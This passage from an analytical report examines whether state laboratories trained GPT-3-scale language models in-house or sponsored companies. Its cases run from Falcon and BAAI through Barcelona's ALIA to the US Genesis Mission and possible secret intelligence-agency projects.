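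The institute could rent chips and still claim to have built the model itself, but LightOn's role complicates that claim. The paper on Falcon's training text had nine authors, and five of them worked for LightOn, a French company. Two of the five, Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow, had helped design BLOOM. In effect, a rich state had paid for a small, experienced team as well as the chips. In 2023 Launay, Hesslow and a LightOn colleague left to found a start-up. The institute continued with its own staff, and its 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2, released in May 2024, was comfortably above the GPT-3-scale threshold.

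The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not one of the three Chinese laboratories that Ding and Xiao profile, trained the 104-billion-parameter InternLM on 1.6 trillion tokens in 2023. It shared the work with SenseTime, a large AI company, and with universities in Shanghai and Hong Kong. In January 2025 it released an 8-billion-parameter model under its own name, trained with about 2e23 FLOP. Later that year it built Intern-S1, a much larger scientific model, on top of an Alibaba model.

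Peng Cheng Laboratory's 200-billion-parameter model would have reached the threshold of 1e23 FLOP after 83 billion tokens, and it was very probably trained on at least that many. The laboratory's cluster of 4,096 Ascend 910s could do GPT-3's computation in 12 days at 30 percent utilisation. But the chips and training software came from Huawei, and outsiders cannot tell how many Huawei engineers worked on the model. BAAI's Aquila2-34B is a clearer case. BAAI trained it on about two trillion tokens, and even half that number would have taken it past the threshold. It may well be the first documented GPT-3-scale model from a state in-house laboratory, almost three and a half years after GPT-3.

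Barcelona's supercomputing centre is the clearest example. The Spanish and Catalan governments and a public university own the centre, which trained Salamandra 7B and ALIA-40B on its own machine, MareNostrum 5. Salamandra was trained on 12.9 trillion tokens and ALIA on about 9.4 trillion, with unusually large shares of Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician text. The centre used NVIDIA's chips and free software, as almost everyone does, but no company helped design or train the models. Unlike Oak Ridge, the centre had an explicit order from its government to produce a general language model.

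Argonne had a far bigger machine than Barcelona but made less progress. Its supercomputer, Aurora, has more than 60,000 Intel processors. In 2023 Intel announced plans for a trillion-parameter scientific model there, but Aurora was years late and hard to keep stable. Members of the AuroraGPT project have described a 7-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens. The computation itself, 8.4e22 FLOP, would have been a small job for Aurora.

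The Dutch project GPT-NL was also slow, but for a different reason. The research organisation TNO, the national forensic institute and the universities' computing cooperative SURF got €13.5 million for it in 2023 and had not released a model by the end of 2025. They had decided to train only on text they had permission to use, so they spent much of that time negotiating with publishers and archives.

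### Were pay and bureaucracy the obstacle?

Barcelona and Oak Ridge found enough people despite low pay. A GPT-3-scale project needs about ten, and a laboratory that already employs hundreds of computing specialists can find most of them among its own staff. Swiss public engineers, also on low pay, kept the Apertus run going. Pay matters more for keeping people whose skills have just become valuable, and the departures from Abu Dhabi are consistent with this. But the Abu Dhabi institute replaced those who left within a year, by which time many more people had the skills.

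Prestige seems to depend a good deal on what a state can offer. Abu Dhabi could give LightOn's researchers more than ten times as many chips as they had for BLOOM, which may matter more than the employer's name to someone who wants to train large models.

There is better evidence that bureaucracy was an obstacle. Yearly competitions for computing time, shared machines and the need to get permission for every text all slow a project down, though each exists for a good reason. The projects in Barcelona and Abu Dhabi avoided much of this delay because their governments had given the models priority.

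Cottier's list leaves out the laboratory's mission, which explains more of the American record than anything on it. Oak Ridge had the chips throughout and the engineering expertise by 2023, but it produced only a training recipe because nobody had asked it for a model. Cottier's explanation works better for 2020 to 2022, when a laboratory that wanted to train a model would have had to compete for a few dozen people with the right experience.

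### Is sponsorship still the norm?

Most governments that have sought a national language model since 2025 have paid or equipped someone else to train it. Surveys that sort models by country can hide this. For example, *A Review of Large Language Models (LLMs) Development* (Choi, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, credits BLOOM to France and Falcon to the United Arab Emirates. These credits fairly reflect who funded the models but do not show who trained them.

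| Programme | Who trains the models | What the state provides | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's sovereign AI project | companies in competition | chips, data, help with salaries | three models of 1.4e24 to 2.0e24 FLOP by January 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | mainly start-ups, plus a university consortium | subsidised chips, grants | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, about 7e23 FLOP, February 2026 |
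| EU-supported projects | universities and small firms | supercomputer time, grants | EuroLLM-22B (5.4e23 FLOP), TildeOpen 30B (3.6e23 FLOP) |
| US Genesis Mission | Arcee AI, for the first open model | scientific data, tasks, evaluation | Genesis-Science-1, announced July 2026 |

In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build language models, set a budget of about 530 billion won, and required the teams to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the government advanced LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage to the next round. It dropped the other two teams, including Naver, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba. The three remaining models all use a mixture-of-experts design and were trained with between four and seven times GPT-3's compute. The state funded and evaluated the models, but its own institutes trained none of the three.

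India gave its largest early allocation, 4,096 H100s for six months, to Sarvam AI, a start-up founded in 2023. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. The government also funds a form of public development through BharatGen, a university consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

The European Union's support is more scattered. A group of universities and companies trained EuroLLM on MareNostrum 5. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology firm, trained TildeOpen after winning two million hours on a Finnish public supercomputer. A larger project, OpenEuroLLM, has 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million. BLOOM's combination of a public machine, academics and a small company has become the European standard. Spain is the main exception, because its supercomputing centre does everything itself.

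The United States is the most informative case because its government has the most hardware. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and the Department of Energy leads it through its 17 national laboratories. In July 2026 the department and Arcee AI, the start-up that had trained Trinity Large, announced the programme's first open model, Genesis-Science-1. According to *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (Arcee AI, 2026), Arcee secures the computing, prepares the training text, trains the model and releases it, while laboratory scientists supply reviewed data, define research tasks and check the results.

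The French state lent BLOOM's developers a computer. For Genesis-Science-1, the company has to find its own, even though its partner owns several of the world's fastest computers. The announcement doesn't give the model's size or token count, so nobody can yet say how it compares with GPT-3.

Genesis-Science-1 is part of a wider plan for open models, and the Department of Energy will invite new contributions about every three months (Bennet, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Much of the rest of the Genesis Mission gives scientists access to models that others have trained. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway where researchers pick a commercial or open model and start work, with "No waiting on procurement". The 297 projects funded in the first year apply AI to science (Department of Energy,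 *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). In October the laboratories published a set of instructions for AI coding tools (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research*, 2026).

Even so, the funding is contentious. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, who runs the programme, had to push back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. A laboratory that proposed to spend tens of millions of dollars on its own general model would face the same complaint, and free models from companies would be an obvious alternative.

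Sponsorship is therefore still the norm for national programmes, as Cottier expected, but his explanation is out of date. In 2022 states sponsored outside groups because those groups had scarce talent. By 2026 several state laboratories had shown they could do the work themselves, yet most governments still preferred to pay a company, perhaps because they also wanted to create an industry, as South Korea and India openly say they do.

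### What about secret projects?

This report has so far covered only announced models. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had trained GPT-3-like models in secret, but he knew of none.

The public record since then suggests that American agencies have mainly bought language models from companies. In 2023 the CIA said it was building a ChatGPT-like tool for its analysts, without naming the underlying model. In May 2024 Microsoft disclosed that it had installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection. Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security customers in June 2025, and a month later the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

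America's nuclear weapons laboratories also adapt other people's models. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos jointly trained Meta's Llama 3 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, further on recent scientific papers. Each laboratory kept its text on site and exchanged only the model's weights. Livermore used El Capitan, which has about 44,500 AMD chips, each with a low-precision peak of 980 teraFLOP/s. At 30 percent utilisation, El Capitan could in principle do GPT-3's training computation in under seven hours, though a real run would have the same problem of idle chips as Summit.

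MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre whose computers serve users at several security levels, trains some models from scratch. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes one with 350 million parameters that processes computer code in binary form. Training used 256 of the 632 H100s in a new cluster. The full cluster could perform 1e23 FLOP in about a week at 30 percent utilisation.

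The clearest sign of a state agency building its own model comes from Israel. In March 2025 journalists reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch, had developed a language model from a huge store of intercepted Arabic conversations, with help from reservists who worked at American technology companies. Commercial models were poor at the spoken dialects the unit cared about. The reports leave unclear whether the unit trained the model from scratch or adapted an existing one, and give no figure for compute. But they show why an agency with private text it could never hand to a supplier might build its own model.

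A training run of GPT-3's size would have been easy to hide. Judging by BLOOM's electricity use, a cluster like the one Meta used for OPT-175B draws less than half a megawatt, under 1 percent of the 65 megawatts planned for the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah. Such a cluster would have cost about $30 million, a small item in an American intelligence budget of more than $80 billion. Hiring would have been the hardest part to conceal, because so few people had the relevant experience in 2021.

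The failure to find such a project is therefore only weak evidence that none existed. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agency trained such a model by 2022, and a 90 percent chance that the model would have stayed hidden if it had. Finding nothing should lower the estimate only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.90), or about 9 percent. A university would almost certainly have published, so suppose the chance of its model staying hidden is 5 percent. Finding nothing then lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about half of 1 percent.

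The later purchases are only limited evidence against an earlier in-house model. An agency that installs GPT-4 in 2024 probably has nothing as good of its own, but it could still have trained a model at GPT-3's level in 2021 and stopped using it when a better one came on sale.
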